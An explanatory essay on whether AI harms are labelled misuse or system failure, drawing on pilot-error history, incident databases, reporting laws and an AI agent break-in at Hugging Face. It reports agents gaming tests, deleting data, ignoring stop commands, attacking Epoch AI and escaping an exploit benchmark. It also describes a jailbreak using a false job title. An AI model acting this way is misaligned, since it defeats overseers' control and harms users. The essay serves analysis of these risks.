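# How calling an AI harm misuse or system failure shapes safety priorities

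## What misuse and system failure mean, and why the label matters

When an AI system contributes to a harm, editors of incident databases, company safety teams, regulators, courts and reporters mostly describe the event as either misuse by a person or a failure of the system. Many harms fit both descriptions. For example, a fraudster asks a chatbot for a scam letter, and the chatbot writes it even though its maker trained it to refuse such requests. Whether people call this misuse or failure will probably determine whether they focus on the fraudster or the chatbot. People in aviation had a similar argument in the 1940s over crashes that investigators attributed to pilots.

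### Pilot error and cockpit design

During the Second World War, the phrase "pilot error" appeared increasingly often in American accident reports. In one group of accidents, crews of P-47 fighters and B-17 and B-25 bombers landed safely and then retracted the wheels. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) describes how Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at the Wright Field air base in Ohio, investigated these accidents in 1943. The wheel control was beside the control for the flaps, the wing surfaces that help an aircraft fly slowly, and the two were identical switches or nearly identical levers. A pilot who meant to raise the flaps could easily raise the wheels instead. On the C-47 transport, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made this mistake, a difference that carelessness could hardly explain.

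Chapanis's remedy was a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer*, writes slightly more cautiously that the confusion was "virtually eliminated". Roscoe wrote largely from memory and old correspondence, and neither account gives the number of crashes before and after the change, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

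Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied the question more systematically at the same base, where in 1947 they analysed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. In the passage Walsh quotes, they began by describing how responsibility for accidents was customarily divided. Engineers answered for accidents caused by faulty equipment or poor maintenance, and the people in charge of selection, training and operations answered for those caused by pilots' mistakes. An accident classified as pilot error therefore went to people who could choose different pilots or retrain the ones they had, but who had no say over where a lever was placed. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, made the same complaint about psychologists, who had usually accepted the engineers' machine as finished and helped men adapt to it.

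An undated postwar newspaper item, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gives figures from an air force study that was almost certainly this one. Half the errors involved operating the wrong control, and one in eight involved confusing flaps and wheels. Fitts and Jones concluded that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their skill or experience, and that designing and placing controls to suit people would make the errors much rarer. The spread across pilots is the main support for this argument, because better selection could have removed most of the errors if a few bad pilots had made them, but could do little about errors that nearly every pilot made.

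A companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), reached the same view of 270 errors in reading instruments. In 36 of them, a pilot had misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. No single class of pilot or level of experience accounted for the errors, and Fitts and Jones thought that proper design could eliminate most of them, after much more research. They directed their recommendations first to the laboratories responsible for the instruments, but also asked the offices for pilot selection, training and flight safety to review the findings. This added designers to the people who had to act, without removing anyone else. Pilots had volunteered their accounts anonymously, so the accounts are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make but poor evidence of how many crashes each kind caused. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted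 the questions for drivers and computer users and found that the two groups made very similar control errors.

Chapanis noticed the problem with the controls before anyone renamed the error, so the new name can't explain the new knobs. The old name didn't stop everyone from considering design, either. The newspaper item kept "pilot error" in its headline, but Robert Garrett, the senior accident investigator interviewed for it, wanted standardised cockpits as well as more training. The custom that Fitts and Jones described is better evidence that labels matter, because an organisation had assigned the duty to prevent accidents according to the category of cause.

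The comparison with AI is also limited, because those pilots wanted to land. A wheel-shaped knob helps prevent mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a pilot who wanted to crash.

### The terms

Misuse has two senses, and companies and courts switch between them. In the malicious sense, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In the rule-breaking sense, a person uses it in a way its maker forbids, whatever the reason. An act often fits both senses. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites users of the forum 4chan who used a company's voice software to imitate celebrities saying hateful things. But a sixteen-year-old who signs up for a service whose terms require users to be adults breaks the maker's rule without meaning any harm. And a man who uses a "nudify" app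 to make a fake nude picture of a colleague acts maliciously while using the product as its maker intended.

A company that says "the user misused our product" may mean that the user set out to hurt someone, or only that the user broke the terms of service. Product liability law also recognizes foreseeable misuse, which covers uses that a maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected. The maker may have to design against these uses or warn users about them.

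System failure means that the AI system does something its maker did not intend, whether because of a plain error, a weak safeguard or misalignment. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users or limiting who has access. Because weak safeguards count, the chatbot that writes the scam letter is a case of both misuse and system failure. Under a narrower definition, a model that competently follows a bad instruction would be working properly. That would separate the categories more clearly, but it would also decide the disputed cases in the maker's favour before anyone had examined them.

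Misalignment is the kind of system failure in which the AI knowingly acts against what its developer intended. A programming agent told to repair software until it passes a set of tests might delete the tests instead, even though its written reasoning shows it understood that the developer wanted working software. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine because it has the fact wrong is mistaken rather than misaligned. Google DeepMind, for example, divides its safety work among misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

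Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives or from the interaction of many actors, and that no actor could have prevented alone. The idea came into AI policy as a criticism of the other categories.

### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing all AI risk into misuse and accidents (harms from systems behaving in unintended ways). They argued that both perspectives tend to focus attention on only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Governments then concentrate on that step by writing ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing the culprit. The chain is usually longer, and people could have intervened at many earlier points.

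Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better vision software would not have addressed the reasons the brake was off.

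Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a test for when to think structurally. They ask whether the level of risk would have stayed about the same if one person or organisation had behaved differently. If so, it may be more useful to ask what conditions made the harm likely than what triggered it. Their clearest example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Historians still disagree about whether this helped cause the war.

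By the same test, the Uber crash is a mixed case, since a single decision to leave the brake on would have saved the victim. The incentives explain why the engineers disabled it, and why engineers at another firm under the same pressure might do the same. This makes the structural argument more convincing as a reason to keep investigating after finding the immediate cause than as a separate category of incident. The argument also leaves open how far back to investigate. Chapanis went back one step, from the pilot's action to the design of the lever, and that was enough to keep the wheels down.

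### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, makes a different objection to both terms. "X-risk" means existential risk, above all the risk that AI causes human extinction. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, expects developers to release dangerous systems recklessly because they keep the gains while everyone shares the danger, much as they do with climate change. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the outcome, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, proposed distinguishing catastrophes that the people who switched on the AI wanted from those they did not. Krueger replied, "A known side-effect is not an accident." A developer who foresees a real chance of disaster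 and goes ahead anyway does not intend the disaster, but cannot claim to be surprised by it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, understood the word "accident" differently. He wrote that it seems to assign blame when a company puts a product on the market. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, for example, and people blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but argued that talk of accidents also leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives all push them towards less care.

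That reply usefully changes the subject from what "accident" means to what people do after hearing it. The second question could be tested, but both sides relied on their own sense of how the word is used. Byrnes pointed out that everyone speaks of the Three Mile Island accident, although the official commission assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also gave the best practical reason for keeping some distinction. Newcomers tend to assume that the danger of AI lies in bad people using it, even after many explanations, and the other possibility is hard to explain without a name for it. Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as if they covered everything, and Byrnes agreed that for extinction risks they do not. "System failure" avoids part of the quarrel, since a system can fail through negligence as well as bad luck.

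### Two ways of redrawing the line

Hoffmann closely studied more than 200 reports of actual harm in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and identified six mechanisms by which AI use leads to harm. Only the first three in the table involve an intention to harm.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Remedies Hoffmann discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps | Bans, or strict rules where society accepts the harm, as in defence |
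| Misuse | The user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | State-backed hackers use ChatGPT for phishing | Controls on output, restricted access |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker interferes with how the system behaves | Users get round ChatGPT's safeguards | Security for the whole system, with backups for parts that fall |
| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates home-care hours for disabled people | Testing, standards, a way to appeal |
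| Failures of human oversight | Supervisors miss or accept a bad output | Reviewers uphold a voice system's false alarms | Better interfaces, work on cognitive bias |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone has put it | Starbucks scheduling software gives staff erratic hours | Impact assessment before adoption |

The extra categories change who has to act. A victim of a fake nude picture suffers the same whether the software was a purpose-built app or a general image generator that somebody abused, but preventing the harm means stopping the developer in the first case and the user in the second. It can be hard to tell which case applies. When Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89, but 48 incidents could have been either misuse or harm by design because outsiders could not tell what software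 was involved. Hoffmann also treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and counts doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is defensible, though it will classify some harms caused by reckless developers as unintentional.

The voice system in the table shows what we would miss if we could only choose between misuse and system failure. A testing organisation used software to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English exam for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers should have taken that figure as a sign that the tool was broken, but they still classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the government cancelled visas. People who call this a system failure will ask for better software, but under Hoffmann's category the human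 review needs fixing too.

The label "failure of human oversight" could also put blame on the operator, as "pilot error" did. American road safety investigators found that in many crashes of cars with driver-assistance software, the software had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The label would be harsh on a driver who had no time to react, so Hoffmann attributes part of the problem to the manufacturers' design.

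The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, uses a second scheme, which sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malicious use" covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons, but the word "malicious" excludes people who break a company's rules without meaning harm. "Malfunctions" groups two problems that an engineer would approach quite differently: ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

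Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Their main examples are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. This category overlaps with structural risk but isn't identical to it. A war that two nuclear powers stumble into because they fear each other's AI would be structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, even without widespread deployment. Bengio and colleagues also differ from Hoffmann on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They treat it as a threat to human autonomy, under systemic risks, while Hoffmann treats it as a cause of failed oversight. The choice of scheme affects whether someone thinks about a whole population's habits or the reviewers in one office.

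### A model with three factors

For harms that begin with somebody trying to do harm, simple arithmetic helps to show what each label brings into view:

expected harm = attempts at harmful use × chance that safeguards fail × damage per success

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a month to get scam messages from a chatbot, its safeguards fail 2% of the time, and each success costs victims £500 on average. The expected harm is £100,000 a month. Halving any one of these three numbers would halve the harm, so it makes sense to target whichever is cheapest to reduce.

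People who call the problem misuse tend to work on the first factor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that the misuse perspective focuses attention on a malicious person's motives, incentives and access, so the natural measures are bans, prosecutions and identity checks. People who call it a system failure tend to work on the second, through better training, filters and tests. These are only tendencies. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. Although this was a worry about misuse, the developers responded by adding safeguards.

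Calling a harm misuse or system failure does not naturally lead people to consider the third factor. Bengio and colleagues discuss this factor under the heading of societal resilience, which includes stronger infrastructure and institutions that can absorb a shock when prevention fails.

The factors also affect one another. If halving the failure rate persuades a fifth of the fraudsters to give up, the monthly harm falls to £40,000 instead of £50,000. But the fraudsters who still get through may be the most skilled, which would raise the damage per success. For harms that nobody attempts, such as a wrong medical answer to an honest question, the first factor has to be the number of ordinary uses. Structural risks fit the formula badly because the incentives behind them can change all three factors at once.

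Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a text message that poses as a bank and tells customers to move their savings to a "safe" account. The chatbot refuses. He says he trains bank staff to spot fraud and needs realistic samples, and the chatbot writes ten. He sends them to two hundred people, and a retired teacher loses £9,000.

| Who | If the label is misuse | If the label is system failure |
|---|---|---|
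| Police | Trace the sender and seek charges | No new task |
| The company's abuse team | Close the account, look for similar ones, warn other AI firms | Pass the conversation to the engineers |
| Engineers who train the model | No new task | Retrain it so that an unproven job title does not overturn a refusal |
| Testers | No new task | Try other false job titles before the next release |
| Company managers | Tighten the terms of service, consider identity checks | Decide whether to restrict the model until the repair works |
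| The regulator | Ask how the company detects abusive users | Ask how often the safeguard fails, and check the repair |
| The teacher's lawyer | Pursue the sender, if anyone can find him | Ask whether the company owes compensation |

The company can and should work through both columns. The label matters when staff are short or when one column is more embarrassing than the other. If the company only closes the account, it has described the event truthfully but the next sender can use the same trick, while retraining the model alone leaves a fraudster at large with two hundred phone numbers. Neither column includes the bank, although a day's delay on large first payments to a new account might have saved the teacher's money under either label.

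The engineers' repair may also block people who really do train bank staff, because they will ask for the same ten messages. Hoffmann calls this the trade-off between misuse and use. A model has no access to the intention behind a request, so a safeguard strong enough to block phishing emails will probably block some ordinary emails too.

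## How incident databases and reporting laws assign causes

Published statistics on how often people misuse AI and how often AI systems fail come mostly from databases of news stories. An editor groups the articles about an event into one entry, and a person or a language model labels the entry with a cause. An early entry in the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann used, shows how uncertain these labels can be.

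### From a news story to a label

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that talked like a teenager and based its replies on its exchanges with users. Some users sent it abusive messages, and it began writing racist, sexist and antisemitic posts. Microsoft shut it down within a day. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company said trolls had "attacked" the service.

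Reporters disagreed about why Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages. The Verge wrote that Twitter had taught the chatbot to be racist, and Wired told readers it was their fault, while an essay on Medium called Tay an example of bad design. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* collects 28 of these reports, including Microsoft's apology. The entry lists Microsoft and Tay as the parties that developed and deployed the system, and Twitter users as the people harmed. It does not list the Twitter users who provoked the messages as a separate party.

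The AI Incident Database counts as an incident any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Tay qualifies whoever was at fault, so the cause is recorded only in the labels. In one copy of the Tay page from 2024, a language model had labeled the main cause "AI" and the intent "unintentional". In a copy of the Japanese version, *インシデント 6*, from the same year, the labels were "human" and "intentional". Someone counting misuse would include Tay only if they used the Japanese page. Both pages have the same 28 reports, so the difference almost certainly comes from the classifier.

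Slides about the database, posted on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, offer a third answer. They distinguish unintentional accidents, intentional misuse, and security incidents, in which the AI system is the target. They list Tay as a security incident. The slides also give companies a different job for each type, such as cataloguing accidents to make better products and collaborating on security incidents to make more secure ones.

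Human editors face the same difficulty. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor at the database, reviewed 109 entries added between February and April 2026. He grouped together seven failures of AI agents and workflow tools, including a case in which a programming agent reportedly deleted a company's production database. He put five cybersecurity cases in another group and described them as "misuse rather than malfunction". In one of those, someone reportedly jailbroke Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help steal Mexican government data. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have prevented, so this was also a system failure in the broad sense. Atherton acknowledged the overlap and sorted each case by its "main posture". This is a reasonable way to organise a list, but the totals then count only one cause per case.

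### What each taxonomy records

The database hosts several taxonomies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) attributes this to an assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The taxonomies also address different questions.

The MIT causal taxonomy has three fields. "Entity" records the main cause as AI, human or other. "Intent" records whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the harm happened before or after deployment. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, built the tool that uses a language model to fill in these fields.

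The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is closer to an engineer's investigation, covering what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. Each answer is marked "known" or "potential" because news reports rarely contain enough evidence to settle a technical cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) notes that reports of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details to tell one crash from another.

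CSET's harm taxonomy classifies incidents by the damage. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and actual harm from potential harm.

The fake bank messages that cost a retired teacher £9,000 would probably receive these labels:

| Taxonomy | Labels for the scam | Incidents labelled |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal | Human, intentional, after deployment | 988 on the database's own page |
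| GMF | Writing text; a language model; a weak safeguard, marked "potential" | 188 in 2024 |
| CSET harm | Tangible harm: financial loss | 214 in 2024 |

Only GMF would direct anyone to the safeguard. But its questions suit technical failures and would fit a "nudify" app badly, because the app does what its maker intended. CSET's label would be the same if the chatbot had sent the teacher a wrong account number by mistake, so it is useful for adding up losses but not for deciding who should prevent them.

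Most trend figures rely on the MIT labels, mainly because a language model can label incidents much faster than people can.

### What the counts add up to

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, in a copy from July 2026, gives totals for 988 incidents:

| Field | Totals |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

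At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents, or 31%, must have the entity "AI", because only 289 incidents in total have the entity "human" or "other". The labels "human" and "intentional" are therefore not interchangeable names for misuse.

The definitions explain how this can happen. An outcome is intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal, but the definition does not specify whose goal. An AI system can be the main cause if it generated the harmful content. A deepfake, which is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI, could therefore be "AI" because software made it and "intentional" because a fraudster wanted it. The "human" label is just as broad, since it includes developers who carelessly choose poor training data. All four combinations are possible:

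| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | A fraudster clones someone's voice | A developer chooses poor training data |
| **AI** | A system deceives people because its developer programmed it to | A system picks up bias from incomplete data |

None of the four combinations corresponds to misalignment. The combination of "AI" and "intentional" looks closest, but it includes systems that do exactly what their developers wanted.

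A separate MIT taxonomy sorts incidents by type of risk, and one of its seven domains is "malicious actors and misuse". This domain has 283 incidents, so at least 133 of the intentional ones are in other domains, such as discrimination or privacy. Misuse could account for 28%, 29% or 42% of the same 988 incidents, depending on which of the three labels someone uses.

The risk taxonomy also has a domain for AI safety failures and limitations, with 261 incidents. Of these, 253 are in the subdomain for systems that lack capability or robustness, which leaves at most eight for the other four subdomains, including the one for AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes. Misalignment therefore makes up less than 1% of the 988 incidents with labels on the page. But the database's numbering had already passed 1,600 by then, and many cases involving AI agents are too recent to be among those 988.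 In one later entry, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that MIT's tracker covered 1,600 incidents by November 2026. That month, the numbering on the front page of the AI Incident Database reached 1,828. The initiative classifies about half of the incidents in its tracker as intentional, up from 42% in the earlier, smaller set. Malicious actors are the largest domain, and most incidents in it are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation.

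A pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives some evidence of how far to trust the classifier. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled ten incidents independently and then settled their differences. The team compared labels from eight language models with the agreed labels. On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the agreed labels more often than the two reviewers had originally matched each other.

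That result is encouraging, but timing, one of the three causal fields, was an easy test. Because 97% of the 988 incidents happened after deployment, a model could score well on that field by always giving the same answer. Agreement between a model and a reviewer also doesn't fix a loose definition, since both might label a deepfake "AI" and "intentional". The models had to choose one answer for each field, but MIT suggests that future versions could score how well every category fits, which would help classify a fraud that also exposed a weak safeguard.

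The pilot's results may also explain the Tay case. When the team ran each model three times on the same incident, the most consistent model gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent only 69%. Revisions to the tool can also change labels. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Tracker* (2025) reclassified every incident with a new version in June 2025, and the team plans to do so again. Differences between old and new totals may therefore partly reflect the change in software.

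### Whether people are misusing AI more

In 2021, when the database was much smaller, Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in 8 of its 92 incidents, or 9% (*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*). According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of intentional incidents and the share with humans as the main cause both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

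The figures of 9% and half can't be compared to measure a change in misuse, because "malicious" is narrower than "intentional". Williams and Yampolskiy counted eight malicious cases, but only six involved people trying to cause trouble. In the other two, they regarded the AI itself as the malicious party. One was a video game opponent that exploited a bug to overpower players, and the other involved bots that kept undoing one another's edits on Wikipedia. The yearly rise in MIT's figures is better evidence that misuse increased, because one method produced all the labels.

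Deepfakes explain much of that rise. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, reports that incidents involving malicious actors had increased eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake videos had featured in more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The news site Cybernews found that deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 incidents recorded in 2025 (TechRound, 2026). Because so much of the growth comes from one technology, it is weak evidence of whether people are misusing chatbots or coding agents more often.

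Even for deepfakes, more entries need not mean that the technology has become more dangerous to use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that raw counts combine three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is reported

The number of incidents in a database would double if twice as many people used a system, if each use became twice as likely to cause harm, or if journalists covered twice as many of the harms. Each explanation calls for a different response, and we can't tell from the count alone which one is right.

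Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns a system failure. They estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase in entries. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot traffic, they estimated that this happened in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, even though the total harm grew.

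These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. The researchers' model also gave only a 59% chance that the risk per conversation was falling while use was rising. Still, the example shows that entries can rise sharply even as systems become safer. A regulator would want both the rate of harm and the number of people harmed, since the number can keep growing while the rate falls.

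The same method works poorly for misuse because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They reached a result for voice-cloning fraud only by using the general population in place of the people fraudsters had targeted. Misuse has grown more than any other category in the database, but its rate is the hardest to calculate.

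A rising share is somewhat better evidence than a rising count, because greater press interest in AI should raise reports of misuse and of system failure together. But a share can still be distorted by biases that affect one more than the other. News databases favour sudden, dramatic events with vocal, English-speaking victims. A fake advertisement with a famous doctor is public from the start, but if a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes, the lender may replace it before anyone notices the pattern. Missing such cases would make system failures look rarer than they are.

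There is also a bias in the other direction, because one entry can stand for thousands of deliberate harms. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, too many for any editor to enter one by one.

Editors' research choices also affect which harms a database records. Between May and July 2026, editors added 148 incidents, compared with 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three before that. The number rose partly because Atherton noticed AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched local news for earlier cases. Of the 25 new entries about political influence, 14 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The search was worthwhile because it preserved cases that the international press had ignored, but most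 of the harms it added to the totals were deliberate.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second large collection, which finds AI incidents automatically but can't settle whether misuse or system failure caused them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that its data supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. By September 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it* covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so an incident can be included without being classified as misuse or failure. The entries show the type of harm, the system's task and often its degree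 of autonomy, but not intent.

The monitor's incident count is also misleading. Its software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that some of the growth in the count comes from increased coverage of AI.

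Deliberate harm, especially with deepfakes, makes up a growing share of the incidents that journalists report and editors record. Actual misuse has very likely grown too, since deepfake tools have become better and easier to get. But the databases can't show how much it has grown, or whether it has grown faster than ordinary failures.

It is also unclear whether these labels have changed anyone's decisions. MIT says that the *World Disasters Report* and TIME have used its results, so the labels influence what people read about AI. In a survey by Mengesha and colleagues, 80% of 44 people who work on AI risk said they would apply a method that adjusts for use. This is evidence of demand for such a method, and perhaps of dissatisfaction with the existing counts, but it doesn't show that any regulator or company acted differently because of them.

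### What the law requires companies to report

Legal definitions have a more direct effect, because they determine whether a company has to tell the authorities anything. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can use several taxonomies at once, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause real trouble because each one creates obligations. The three main laws compare as follows:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Date of application |
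|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI | A "critical safety incident" | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar handful of frontier developers | The same, since the final text adopted California's definition | January 2027 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | A "serious incident" | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed |

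The European date may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An earlier version of New York's law tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars of damage.

Under SB 53, four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
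- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

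Only the last of the four can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it describes misalignment rather than misuse. If a terrorist got useful advice from a model but the attack failed, the definition does not seem to require a report. Police may discover a failed attack, while only the developer is likely to notice a model evading its monitoring, which could justify the difference. But the developer may also be the only one with a record of what the terrorist asked.

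Even SB 53's clause on deception is narrow. In October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The testing firm Trajectory Labs was running the agents in a safety evaluation, and Epoch had not approved the first of the three events. This case, Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, probably falls outside SB 53 because the agents' apparent targets were Epoch and its staff, not the models' developers.

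Article 73, by contrast, depends on the type of system and the harm rather than on anyone's intent. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. The word "incident" is broad enough to include misuse. The clause on rights could cover a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match, which neither American law is likely to cover.

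The main limit of Article 73 of the EU AI Act is that it covers only high-risk systems. Ordinary chatbots and image generators usually aren't high-risk, so most deepfake scams fall outside the article however much money the victims lose. The MIT AI Risk Initiative estimates that 26% of the incidents in its tracker involve high-risk systems and another 5% involve uses that the Act prohibits. These percentages are approximate because the Act's risk levels were the hardest labels for language models to assign in the pilot study. Article 73 also excludes near misses, even serious malfunctions of high-risk systems that someone happens to catch in time. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

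These laws will do little to reduce the public databases' dependence on the news. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the American laws do not require public disclosure, and that European authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents as such. Almost certainly, none of the three laws would have required a company to report the Tay incident or the retired teacher's loss, whether the company called that loss misuse or a failure of its chatbot.

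## Incidents whose label changed as the facts emerged

A company can report an incident only if it knows its own AI took part. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, and for several days nobody knew whose agent it was. Over the next six weeks, the accepted explanation changed from an unknown attacker to OpenAI's models, and then to misalignment.

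### An unknown attacker

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know which model powered the system, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both explanations assume that a person wanted to break in. Hugging Face didn't mention a third possibility, that an AI developer had lost control of its own agents.

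At this stage, Hugging Face blamed an unidentified attacker. It repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alarms. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Other organisations adopted the same description. On 19 July, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offered guidance on "agentic-attacker incidents" in *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026). Two days later, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) still attributed the break-in to "attackers". Most of the early repairs and advice remained useful, because Hugging Face's flaws needed fixing whoever had found them.

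Safeguards against misuse also hindered the victim's investigation. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model instead.

### OpenAI's own models

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software, but at first saw no connection with Hugging Face.

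OpenAI's August technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have proved little, since intruders often route their traffic through other people's machines, but together the matches were convincing.

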